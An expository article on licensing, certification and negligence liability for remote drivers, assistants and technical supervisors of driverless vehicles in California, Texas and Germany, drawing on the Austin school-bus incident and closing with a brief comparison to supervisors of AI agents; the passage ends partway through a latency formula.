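# Licensing and duty of care for people who remotely supervise autonomous systems

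## What remote supervision is and how the law makes people responsible for it

Remote supervision is the work of controlling, advising or watching an automated machine from a distance. Remote supervisors work in control rooms, sometimes on another continent, and oversee driverless taxis, lorries and drones over a data link. They are needed because the machines still encounter situations they cannot handle. A driver behind the wheel can take over, but *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) points out that the arrangement gets more complicated when no driver is on board. Engineers call the places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated system should work its operational design domain, and much remote supervision happens near the limits of those conditions.

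Lawmakers have to decide who may do this work, who grants that permission, and who is liable to pay damages or face punishment when somebody gets hurt. An ordinary motorist usually both holds the licence and bears the liability, but in remote supervision these often fall to different parties. A state may give the permit to the operating company (the organisation that runs the vehicles, drones or other machines) and ask little of the person at the screen, or it may license the person while the employer pays the damages.

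### Three jobs and one stalled car

Early on 1 March 2026, after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped sideways across a road partway through a U-turn and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a bystander's video, nearly two minutes long, in which people plead with the car to move. A person in a control room has one of three jobs, and the job determines what they could do about such a car.

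A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. To clear a blocked lane, for example, the driver would reverse the car and straighten it up, watching the street throughout on the car's cameras, with a slight delay, because avoiding a collision is now the driver's task. *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), distinguishes continuous remote driving, where a person drives the whole trip, from event-based remote driving, where the vehicle normally drives itself and requests a driver only when something unusual happens.

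Companies disagree about whether to let staff drive vehicles remotely. When the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven of them in February 2026, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot drive a truck remotely. Tesla's reply describes direct control as a last resort. Staff can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, a situation close to the Austin case. The report from Markey's office, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance on the screen, or between a command and its effect.

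A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, but does not drive it. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), its assistants see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and they can rewind the footage. In Austin, an assistant might have confirmed that the vehicle behind was an ambulance, or proposed a path for reversing out of the turn. The car's software would then have checked the path against its own sensor data and followed or rejected it. The car normally starts this process by requesting help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, and that none of them watches any car continuously. So if the software fails to register that the car is in somebody's way, it is quite possible that no assistant is watching.

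A monitor with power to stop, by contrast, watches one or more vehicles and can halt them, but neither steers nor advises. A monitor might have noticed the ambulance before any request arrived, but the power to stop would have been little use because the car had already stopped. When a vehicle cannot safely continue, it enters a stable stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. The risk they mean is mainly that of a crash, and stopping may do nothing for a patient waiting behind. The monitor would have had to find a remote driver, an assistant or a roadside crew to help.

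Sometimes an immobilised car needs help from someone on the scene. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for test fleets, requires companies to report how each immobilised car left the lane. The options include a first responder driving it, a company employee sent to the car, and a tow truck.

### Where the jobs blur

People in the field use these terms inconsistently, and the differences matter legally. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical test. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a movement, and then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. The human is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the acting stage. The operator's equipment does not determine whether they are assisting or driving, because an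 operator could turn a steering wheel merely to indicate that the car should go around an object, and the software could treat that as information.

Shi and colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate job, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. The vocabulary from BSI (2023), the British standards body, goes further by defining a remote driver to include someone who only monitors the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". BSI uses the term remote monitoring for looser watching, which may cover several vehicles. If a statute adopted the wider definition of driving, a person who never touched a control could need a driving licence and could commit driving offences. Monitoring is worth keeping separate when the subject is responsibility, because a monitor's typical failing is to leave a machine running, which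 is a different kind of fault from steering it badly or giving it bad advice.

German law requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can both deactivate it and approve manoeuvres, so the role spans more than one of these categories. French rules, as described by DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, separate the operator who carries out remote interventions from a supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures.

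The word "advice" can understate the responsibility a remote assistant takes on. Companies stress that their software stays in control and can refuse a suggestion. But Shi and colleagues describe an assistant telling the vehicle that an area is drivable after the software has detected an object there. The vehicle may then disregard the object and leave its operational design domain, where its collision avoidance is no longer reliable. They consider continuous human monitoring mandatory in that situation, and an assistant who clears a path and moves on to the next request does not provide it.

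### Permission before harm

A state has four main instruments for controlling this work in advance. They differ most in who can take them away.

| Instrument | Who holds it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | The supervisor | The licensing authority, or in some cases a court |
| Employer certification | The supervisor, within one company | The employer |
| Company permit | The operating company | The regulator |
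| Approval of the machine | Usually the manufacturer | The approving authority |

A licence is permission from a public authority without which an activity is unlawful. Certification is a weaker form of approval in which an authority, employer or private body states that a person has shown a given competence, whether or not the law requires it. California uses both. A remote driver there needs a state permit in their own name, while a remote assistant needs an ordinary driving licence plus training and certification by the company. For both roles, the California DMV requires the company to immediately remove anyone who stops meeting the requirements, so the employer will often act first, even where the state issues the permit.

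Employer certification can be quick and specific. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey describes separate certification tests for each type of request, recertification training every six months, and "instant decertification for mistakes", with remedial training before the agent returns to live work. A licensing authority is unlikely to act that fast. But the employer is assessing its own staff while also needing them to fill shifts. Without a shared register, a worker who loses certification at one company may be able to start again at another.

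A company permit lets the regulator influence decisions that no individual supervisor makes, such as staffing levels. California's department can shrink a test fleet, its area or its hours, and can suspend or revoke the permit. One ground is an act or omission by a single employee or contractor that leads the department to find an unreasonable risk. The company normally gets 15 days' notice of suspension or revocation, but none if the department finds an imminent hazard. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reported in November 2026 that California regulators had barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a rolling police road block.

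Rules for approving the vehicle itself vary by jurisdiction. In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. DGITM notes that the EU regulation for fully automated vehicles includes requirements for remote intervention, so approval of hardware and software can carry conditions about the people who support it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the usual remedy for a defect is a recall. Waymo issued a recall in the form of a software update in the same month as the freeway ban.

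### Liability after harm

Revoking a permit does not compensate the person who was hurt. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the main way to seek compensation is a negligence claim, which has four elements. In a hypothetical case that goes beyond anything reported from Austin, a patient dies after an ambulance waits behind a stalled car, and a remote assistant has left the car's request unanswered.

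- **Duty.** The family must show that the assistant owed the patient a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or class of people. Road users generally owe one another such a duty. Courts are more reluctant when the complaint is that someone failed to act, so the family would stress that the assistant had taken on the job of answering.
- **Breach.** The assistant must have fallen below the standard of care, the level of skill and attention against which a court measures the conduct. The court would look at what the screen showed, how many other requests were waiting and what a competent person in that chair would have done.
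- **Causation.** The patient must have been likely to survive had the answer come promptly. Remote assistance adds a complication, because the software can reject advice, and the defence can argue that a good answer would have changed nothing.
- **Damage.** There must be a loss that the law recognises. If the ambulance arrived late and nobody was worse off, there is no claim, however careless the assistant was.

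The family would probably sue the company, since it has the money and the insurance. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It usually does not cover independent contractors. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company oversees them through vendor firms, so a court might first have to decide whose employees they are. A company can also be negligent itself, by training people badly or putting too few on a shift, even if no individual supervisor made a mistake.

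Under strict liability, a claimant must prove causation and damage, but not that anyone was careless. Many countries apply it to defective products, and some, including Germany, apply it to keeping a motor vehicle. The supervisor's conduct then matters less to the victim's claim, though it may matter again when companies and insurers settle how much each of them pays.

In a criminal prosecution, the state seeks punishment and has to meet a much higher standard of proof than in a civil claim. Serious charges such as manslaughter generally require more than ordinary carelessness, which may be enough for minor driving offences. An employer can pay damages on a supervisor's behalf, but a supervisor sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally.

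In professional discipline, a licensing board or similar body decides whether someone should go on practising. It can reprimand, suspend or strike off a practitioner, often without proof that anyone was harmed, but it does not compensate victims. These powers only work against people who hold a licence or are on a register. An employer can dismiss a remote assistant whose only credential comes from that employer, but no board can bar the assistant from the occupation.

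### Licences and carelessness

A licence is evidence that someone met a standard when they were tested, but it does not show what they did on the day of an accident. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant had supplied incorrect information. Waymo requires every assistant to hold a driving licence and to pass a test for each type of request, so if the company followed its own rules, this assistant had met both requirements.

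The lack of a licence is often weak evidence of liability for an accident, because it may not have caused the accident. Suppose a remote driver's permit lapsed last week, and the vehicle hits a child even though the driver braked as fast as anyone could. The driver has broken the licensing rule and may be fined, but the lapse did not cause the collision. New York's highest court reasoned this way in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), holding that a patient treated by a chiropractor without a medical licence still had to prove a lack of skill or care. The state's legislature later changed the rule for medicine, making unlicensed practice sufficient evidence of negligence unless the defendant rebuts it. American courts often treat breach of a safety statute as negligence, or as evidence of it, but they have been more hesitant to do so with licensing statutes.

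A missing licence can still point towards something relevant. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and the senator's office asks whether the assistant in the school-bus incident had an American one. In a negligence claim the document itself would count for little. Whether the assistant knew that drivers must stop for a school bus with its sign out would count for a lot. (Waymo's letter says that it trains its overseas assistants on local road rules.)

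### Doctors at a distance, and AI agents

Telemedicine is a useful comparison, even though the doctor treats a patient rather than supervising a machine, because it has long-standing law on skilled judgement exercised at a distance and across borders. Medical boards and courts have had to decide whose licence counts when doctor and patient are in different places, when a remote consultation creates a duty of care, and whether the standard of care should drop because the doctor could not physically examine the patient. The dispute over Philippine driving licences is a version of the first question. Medical regulation also differs in that it starts by licensing the individual, whereas much of the control over remote assistants runs through their employers.

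An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools, with limited human input. An agent settling a firm's invoices might read emails, query a database and send payment instructions to a bank. An agent supervisor is a person whose assigned task is to direct, monitor, approve or stop the actions of one or more agents. The three jobs from the road roughly apply here too. The supervisor may take over and make a payment personally, answer a question from the agent, or watch a log of its actions while able to stop it. Approval is often stricter than on the road, with the agent needing a person's consent before each payment.

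## Remote drivers and remote assistants in the United States

In the United States, the states license drivers and the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles. A person who remotely assists a driverless car doesn't fit well into either system, and what law exists on the subject comes mostly from the states. California's rules are the most detailed. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised them in April 2026, and its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes them as the most comprehensive in the nation.

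California's 2018 rules for driverless cars had a single role for remote staff. The *Order to Adopt* from that time defined a "remote operator" as someone who monitors the vehicle, can talk to its occupants and holds the proper class of licence for it. Some remote operators could also drive the car, but all needed the licence. The 2026 rules split the role in two.

### What California asks of each role

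Section 227.38 of the California DMV's new rules covers remote drivers, and section 227.40 covers remote assistants. Both are in Article 3.7, which governs testing. The requirements below come from the DMV's *Order to Adopt* for that article.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes, in the driver's own name | No |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years, with any endorsements the vehicle needs | Valid |
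| Driving record | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction or suspension in ten | No requirement |
| Company certification | For each driving task | For each type of request |
| Heavy trucks | Commercial licence standards, limits on working hours, drug and alcohol testing | Nothing extra |

Article 3.8 governs deployment, which means running vehicles on public roads outside a testing programme, as a commercial robotaxi service does. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for that article deals with remote staff in one sentence, which tells companies to follow sections 227.38 and 227.40. The table therefore holds for deployed vehicles too. (The fit is slightly loose. A company names its remote drivers to the department when it applies for a testing permit, and deployment applications fall under the other article.)

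The two roles differ most for heavy trucks. A remote assistant for a heavy truck needs only a valid driving licence, which could be an ordinary car licence, and section 227.40 does not limit the assistant's hours. Companies must also explain to the department how they will limit fatigue among remote drivers, but section 227.40 does not require this for assistants. This difference is hard to justify by the nature of the work, because a tired assistant can misread a camera image about as easily as a tired driver can.

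Remote drivers and remote assistants have similar duties in an emergency. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop in its lane, or make it move as a police officer or firefighter directs. A bystander would probably call that last task driving, although a remote assistant does it by instructing the software.

Section 227.40 also does not specify which state or country must issue an assistant's licence. It requires companies to record the place of issue, which suggests that licences from outside California also count. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines therefore seem to qualify.

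### Why assistants do not need a permit

The California DMV originally wanted permits for both remote drivers and remote assistants. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), it argued that remote staff were critical to safety and that their role was growing with driverless fleets. It also wanted police to be able to speak to whoever was helping a car at the time of an incident, or at least to have that person's details.

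The California DMV dropped the permit requirement for remote assistants after companies objected that assistants do not drive. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the permit exists mainly so that the department can monitor a person's driving record, which matters less for someone who never steers or brakes. It adds that assistants may change jobs often, so requiring a permit for each of them would burden the industry. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also objects to treating remote drivers and remote assistants alike.

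The first ground is a reasonable argument against checking assistants' driving records, since speeding points are little evidence of whether someone can tell from a video feed that a bus has its red lights on. It is a weaker argument against requiring permits at all, because the department could have made an assistant's permit depend on a test of traffic law and interpreting images. It also doesn't address how a police officer would find out which assistant was on the line. The company now holds that information, and the department has to ask for it.

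Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The officer has to record the violation, time, place and number plate, but not whether a remote assistant told the car to go, which an officer at the roadside would have no way of knowing.

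Both sections of the rules forbid the manufacturer to use an unqualified person, so even the remote driver's personal permit requirement is enforced partly through the company. Past enforcement has also focused on companies. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators, lists only two manufacturers that the department had acted against, Pony.AI and Cruise. Cruise lost its driverless permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023 and the company was accused of misrepresenting the crash to the department. Until 2026, the department's only formal sanction was to suspend or revoke a permit.

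Much of this system relies on the companies' own assurances. For example, they certify that a remote worker who understands the vehicle's situation will answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, objected to this while the rules were in draft and wanted companies to regularly report data on how often they met the 30-second standard.

### SB 1246 and the ratio that disappeared

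California's Senate Bill 1246, by Senator Dave Cortese, addresses where remote staff may work. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy in *SB 1246* (2026), requires a remote driver to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid for driving in California, of the right class and with any necessary endorsements.

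An earlier, much stricter version would have required remote drivers, remote assistants and the technicians who go out to stranded cars to be in the United States and hold a California licence. It would also have required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three robotaxis. At that ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty for its 3,000 cars, compared with the roughly 70 it has now.

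The enacted law drops the ratio. Instead, a company must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that its own hazard analysis and planning predict. It must also have enough staff for remote drivers or assistants to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. The only exception is for a car whose mobile connection fails because of a wider network breakdown outside the company's control.

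A fixed ratio is easy to check, but one to three is fairly arbitrary, and it would force a company to hire in proportion to its fleet even if its cars rarely requested help. The new duty depends on how much help the cars need, so it will matter most when many need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. If that happened again after July 2028 and the mobile network stayed up, the company would have to respond immediately to every request, however many came at once. The law does not define "immediately", so the department or a court may have to.

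The bill's opening findings, which still reflect the earlier version, state that people "providing remote input" to vehicles must be in the United States, to reduce the risk of connection delays, and that remote assistants must understand California traffic law. The binding sections impose neither requirement on assistants, so Waymo can keep using assistants in the Philippines as long as they only advise. Staff like Tesla's, who can drive a car remotely at low speed, would have to be in the United States to do so in California.

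This gives companies a reason to design their remote tools so that the people using them count as assistants. That could improve safety if the software actually checks each suggestion. It could also lead to tools whose users are formally assistants but leave the software little to decide.

The law lets a city or county sue for new fines of up to $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician as required, and up to $10,000 for a vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. These fines do not cover breaches of the location and licence rule for remote drivers. Companies will also have to send the department quarterly records of how they responded to requests from emergency officials, which will provide some of the data that SFMTA wanted.

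### What seven companies would not disclose

Outsiders do not know how often remote staff help driverless cars. Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often their remote staff intervene, where those staff work, what qualifications they have, how long the connection delays are and how the companies protect the link from attack. All seven refused to disclose how often staff intervene, according to his office.

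The senator's office wants the total number of questions assistants answer because it would show how autonomous the cars are. The total would also help outsiders judge the staff. One wrong answer is alarming if assistants answer a thousand questions a year, but much less so if they answer ten million. Without the total, nobody outside the company can work out an error rate, compare one company's training with another's, or tell whether Philippine staff do better or worse than American staff.

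California's mandatory reports on immobilised cars will not fill this gap, even though companies must list in them any remote assistance they tried first. The reports would not normally include a car that requested help, received an answer and drove on, even if the answer was wrong.

The companies were more forthcoming about their assistants' locations and licences. Waymo was the only one with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lacked an American driving licence. The senator's office argues that road rules differ between countries, that distance adds delay, and that foreign rather than American law may govern data security. On licences, Waymo responds that its assistants advise and do not drive, and it also points to its own training.

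A few of Motional's assistants had no driving licence because a physical disability prevented them from getting one. A licence certifies that a person can operate a car and knows the traffic rules, but an assistant never has to operate a car, so only the knowledge matters for the job. Motional's unlicensed staff may know American traffic law well. Waymo's Philippine staff can drive, but no American state has tested them on its rules. Requiring an American licence would exclude some of Motional's staff for a reason that has little to do with their work.

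The report's evidence comes mostly from the companies' own letters, and the senator was already worried about overseas staff when he sent the questions. The report does not trace any incident to an assistant outside the United States, but it cites the school-bus case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road.

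The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's software already had a poor record with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December, the company told the federal vehicle regulator it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. On 12 January, however, the car acted correctly at first, then drove on because of a person's answer.

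This weakens the main safety argument that all seven companies gave the senator, that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That may work well when an assistant proposes a path and the sensors detect a wall across it, but it works much less well when the software needs the assistant to interpret what the sensors detect. The software requested help because it was not confident about the bus's signals, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. The assistant's one-word answer decided whether the car waited, even though Waymo is right that nobody in Novi touched a brake or a steering wheel.

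The case gives less support to the senator's argument about licences. The assistant was in Michigan, and the foreign licences that the senator's office found at Waymo belonged to its overseas staff. So the person who answered "No" probably held an American licence, and the five other drivers who passed the bus presumably had licences too. In any case, the assistant had to judge whether the signals were active, and someone who knew the school-bus rule could still misread the picture.

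What the assistant saw on the screen would be more informative, as would how long the assistant looked at it and whether the picture was current. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. If the problem was a poor image or a rushed shift, a stricter licence would do little to fix it. A better remedy might be a company rule that a car waits at a possible school bus until two people agree that it can go, since a short delay is far less harmful than hitting a child.

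On this evidence, California's approach looks better than the senator's preferred rule, at least in principle. It requires companies to train and certify assistants for each type of request, which is closer to the skill that failed in Austin than a driving test. Its weakness is that the company designs the test, marks it and keeps the results. The department receives a course outline, and the rules do not require companies to report how many assistants fail or how often certified ones make mistakes.

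Assistants also do more than answer questions. The NTSB also investigated a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Novi phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Staff in one Michigan office were thus helping cars in both Texas and California. California can set conditions for that office because it controls Waymo's permit to operate in the state.

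### Texas and the federal government

Texas, unlike California, does not require personal permits for remote drivers or task-by-task certification for remote assistants. Under section 545.453 of the Texas Transportation Code, enacted in 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator under traffic law while the system is engaged, and the vehicle does not need a licensed human operator. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 2807, added a state authorisation for companies that run driverless vehicles commercially, which the state can withdraw.

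The lighter approach has made Texas attractive to the industry. Trucking Dive reported that Texas and other states were allowing driverless trucks to operate commercially while California was still writing its rules. The approach also makes responsibility clearer, because under Texas traffic law it starts with the owner of the driving system, no matter who gave the wrong answer about the school bus. But the state has no direct way to keep a careless assistant from continuing in the job, or to require better training before an accident happens. Texans may still get some benefit from California's rules, since a company that certifies its staff for one state has little reason to train them differently for another.

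Markey's office found in spring 2026 that no federal standards governed remote assistance. Federal agencies have related powers to set vehicle standards, require companies to report crashes and oversee recalls. Federal rules also govern commercial truck drivers' licences, working hours and drug tests, and California drew on these rules in regulating remote drivers of heavy trucks. The NTSB can investigate a remote assistant's mistake but can only recommend changes.

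Recalls only partly suit this problem, because an assistant's wrong answer is hard to describe as a defect in a car. A regulator could more plausibly argue that the system is defective if it lets a single wrong answer send a car past a school bus. But the regulator would then be regulating how the software responds to the assistant, and would leave the assistant's training to the company.

The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2025, would let driverless trucks run between states. It would exempt trucks driven by software, with nobody on board, from federal rules written for human drivers, including those on working hours and drug testing. California applies the same rules to people who drive heavy trucks remotely. If Congress passed such a bill, courts might therefore have to decide whether a truck with a remote driver still counts as driven by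 software.

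## Remote driving and technical supervision in Germany, Britain, Japan and elsewhere

Germany has separate rules for driverless vehicles, which a technical supervisor can help or switch off but does not normally drive, and for vehicles that a remote driver steers from a control station. The technical supervisor needs far more formal education than a remote assistant in California, who needs only a driving licence and the company's own certification. Britain and Japan put most of the burden on the operating company instead, and Japan does not require the supervisor to have a driving licence.

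### What a technical supervisor does

Since 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles to run in operating areas that a public authority has approved. The rules are in sections 1d to 1f of the Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). The Act defines the technical supervisor as a natural person, so a company cannot fill the role itself or give it to software.

Suppose a delivery lorry blocks the lane, and a driverless minibus could get past only by crossing a solid white line. The minibus must first enter a minimal risk condition, then propose a way to continue and send the supervisor data about the situation. The supervisor must assess the proposal and approve it if the data are good enough to judge by and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the minibus is stuck for another reason, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, which the minibus carries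 out itself. The minibus must not perform any specified manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must instead stay in or return to a minimal risk condition.

The supervisor must also deactivate automated driving as soon as the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and respond to its status reports. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take whatever steps traffic safety requires.

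Almost all of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, which under the Act is meant to operate without permanent monitoring. Like Waymo's assistants, the supervisor may therefore miss a problem that the software does not detect.

The German rules would have treated the school-bus incident in Austin somewhat differently. The assistant in Austin only had to answer a question, whereas the German statute has the supervisor approve a manoeuvre. A supervisor has no duty to approve one when the picture is too poor to judge by, and so has a clear legal reason to leave the vehicle where it is. But the vehicle's own check could fail for the same reason as in Austin.

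The implementing ordinance, known as the AFGBV (Gesetze im Internet, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, 2022), sets further duties once a vehicle has stopped. Before restarting it, the supervisor must investigate why it stopped and whether it needed to, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until the defect has been properly fixed. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic or its flow, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the recorded data. This rule would apply to a car blocking an ambulance, though it sets no time limit in minutes.

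German authorities can also find out how often supervisors intervene, information that seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey. The vehicle's keeper (*Halter*), in practice usually the company that operates it, must record the number and times of approved manoeuvres, as well as commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can demand these data, along with the supervisor's name and evidence of their qualifications. The public has no general right to see this information.

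### Who can be a technical supervisor

Section 14 of the AFGBV sets four requirements for the technical supervisor:

- a degree in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, or a state-certified technician's qualification in one of those fields
- successful completion of the manufacturer's training on that vehicle
- a valid driving licence of the class that the vehicle would need
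- reliability, which the authority judges from a certificate of good conduct and official driving records. More than three penalty points rule a person out.

Parliament last amended the ordinance in May 2026 and left the engineering requirement in place. The main flexibility comes from the second paragraph of section 14, which lets the supervisor use deputies if the owner agrees. Deputies need at least three years' professional experience in transport or with motor vehicles, but no engineering qualification. They need a driving licence only if they approve manoeuvres or drive manually. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and each course ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

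A control room could therefore have one engineer and several deputies who handle most requests. Section 14 does not limit the number of deputies. Oddly, the annual test seems to apply only to deputies, so the engineer in charge could go years without one.

These requirements do not give the supervisor a personal licence. The owner appoints the supervisor, and the state authority reviews the supervisor's documents when deciding whether to approve the operating area. If the owner later appoints someone else, it must immediately notify the authority and submit that person's documents. The authority must revoke its approval if the owner no longer has qualified staff. An engineer who changes employer keeps the degree and the driving licence, but the new employer must also notify the authority, and supervising a different vehicle would require new training from its manufacturer.

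Sections 1d to 1f and section 14 do not specify where the supervisor must sit. During tests of driverless vehicles, however, the AFGBV requires a technical supervisor to be on site and able to override the system.

### Do supervisors need to be engineers?

A 2024 study by the Fraunhofer IAO research institute found that companies consider the required qualifications too high. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) summarises the study in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a review of the law and the market.

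The companies' objection is convincing for approving manoeuvres. Deciding whether a minibus can safely cross a white line requires judging traffic, and an electrical engineering degree helps little with that. The degree is more relevant to working out whether a vehicle stopped because of a faulty sensor and whether it can safely move again. The ordinance combines the two tasks in one job and sets the entry requirement by the harder one. Its rule on deputies partly separates them, but a company still has to find at least one engineer willing to take responsibility for a control room.

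The research service also reports that Continental, a car parts supplier, wants simpler duties to monitor vehicles. The association of German transport companies, VDV, sees open questions about responsibility when several organisations run a service together and one relies on another's qualifications. This could easily happen with a town's bus operator, which may have many experienced drivers but no qualified engineers.

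The technology association Bitkom argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that authorities check the same safety evidence twice, first when the KBA approves the vehicle and again when a state approves the operating area. It wants the second check to cover only whether the roads are suitable. It also wants the rules to expressly permit tests with nobody on board, which are currently difficult because a supervisor must be on the spot.

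There is hardly any operating experience to settle these disputes. By spring 2026 the KBA had approved about 250 test vehicles, but according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages no company had moved a driverless pilot into regular service. The staffing rules are probably not the main reason. The studies and industry statements that the service reviewed mainly cite the lack of internationally harmonised rules, which makes it hard to sell the same vehicle in several countries. Bernd Lange's *Rückenwind aus Niedersachsen* describes an initiative by Lower Saxony and Saarland in the upper house, the Bundesrat, to shorten the path from testing to regular service.

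### Germany's five-year trial of remote driving

A separate German ordinance on remote driving, the StVFernLV, came into force on 1 December 2025. It expires on 30 November 2030 unless the government extends or replaces it. Its full title is *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025).

The ordinance treats remote drivers as drivers under the Road Traffic Act whenever they are controlling the vehicle or should be, so someone who walks away from the controls while the vehicle is moving is still its driver. The usual traffic rules apply, including the limits on driving hours.

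A remote driver must be at least 21 and have held a licence from the EU, the wider European Economic Area or Switzerland for at least three years without interruption. The licence must cover the class of vehicle. The driver must also meet the medical standards for people who carry passengers, see well enough to pick out the relevant information on the screen, and not have severe hearing loss. As with technical supervisors, more than three penalty points disqualify a person.

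The remote driver must also be an employee of the vehicle's owner, and both the driver and the control equipment must physically be in Germany. Remote driving in Germany under an arrangement like Waymo's in the Philippines would therefore be unlawful, and a Philippine licence would not count. Staff who only advise are closer to Germany's technical supervisors, whose location the law does not specify.

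#### Training

The owner trains its own remote drivers, but the ordinance sets the minimum content, much of which an ordinary driving test would not cover. Drivers learn what causes latency and how to compensate for it, how video links fail, and how to take over a vehicle and hand it back. The course also covers workload, loss of awareness of the surroundings, and cybersickness, which is motion sickness that screens can cause. Drivers must also learn to consider the situation of passengers and other road users, perhaps because someone in a control room does not feel the braking or the danger.

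After the course, the owner must regularly check each driver's competence by accompanying trips, recording them or testing the driver on a simulator. It must retrain drivers when the technology or the operation changes, and must not use anyone whose competence is in doubt. The ordinance does not require an independent examiner, a weakness it shares with California's certification of remote assistants.

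The Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute (BASt) has studied remote drivers' aptitude through 19 expert interviews, a comparison with other transport laws and a workshop. These are sensible ways to list what a new job probably demands, but they cannot show whether drivers who meet those demands have fewer crashes.

The trial could produce better evidence on that. Each vehicle owner must have independent researchers evaluate how remote driving affects traffic safety and the drivers themselves, and whether the ordinance's requirements make sense. The owner sends annual interim reports to the KBA, BASt and the state authority, and a final report 36 months after the vehicle's registration. For any vehicle registered after November 2027, the final report will arrive after the ordinance expires. Lawmakers may therefore have to rely mostly on interim reports and a few early projects when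 they decide on its successor.

#### The control station and latency

The ordinance limits the total delay in the control loop to 0.2 seconds under normal conditions. This delay is the time a camera image takes to reach the driver's screen plus the time the driver's command takes to reach the vehicle's steering or brakes.

If the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down. The rule keeps constant the distance that the vehicle covers during the delay, which is its speed multiplied by the latency. At 50 km/h and 0.2 seconds, for example, the vehicle travels 2.78 metres. The permitted speed at a longer delay is

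$$v_{\text{new}} = v \cdot \frac{0.2}{t}$$

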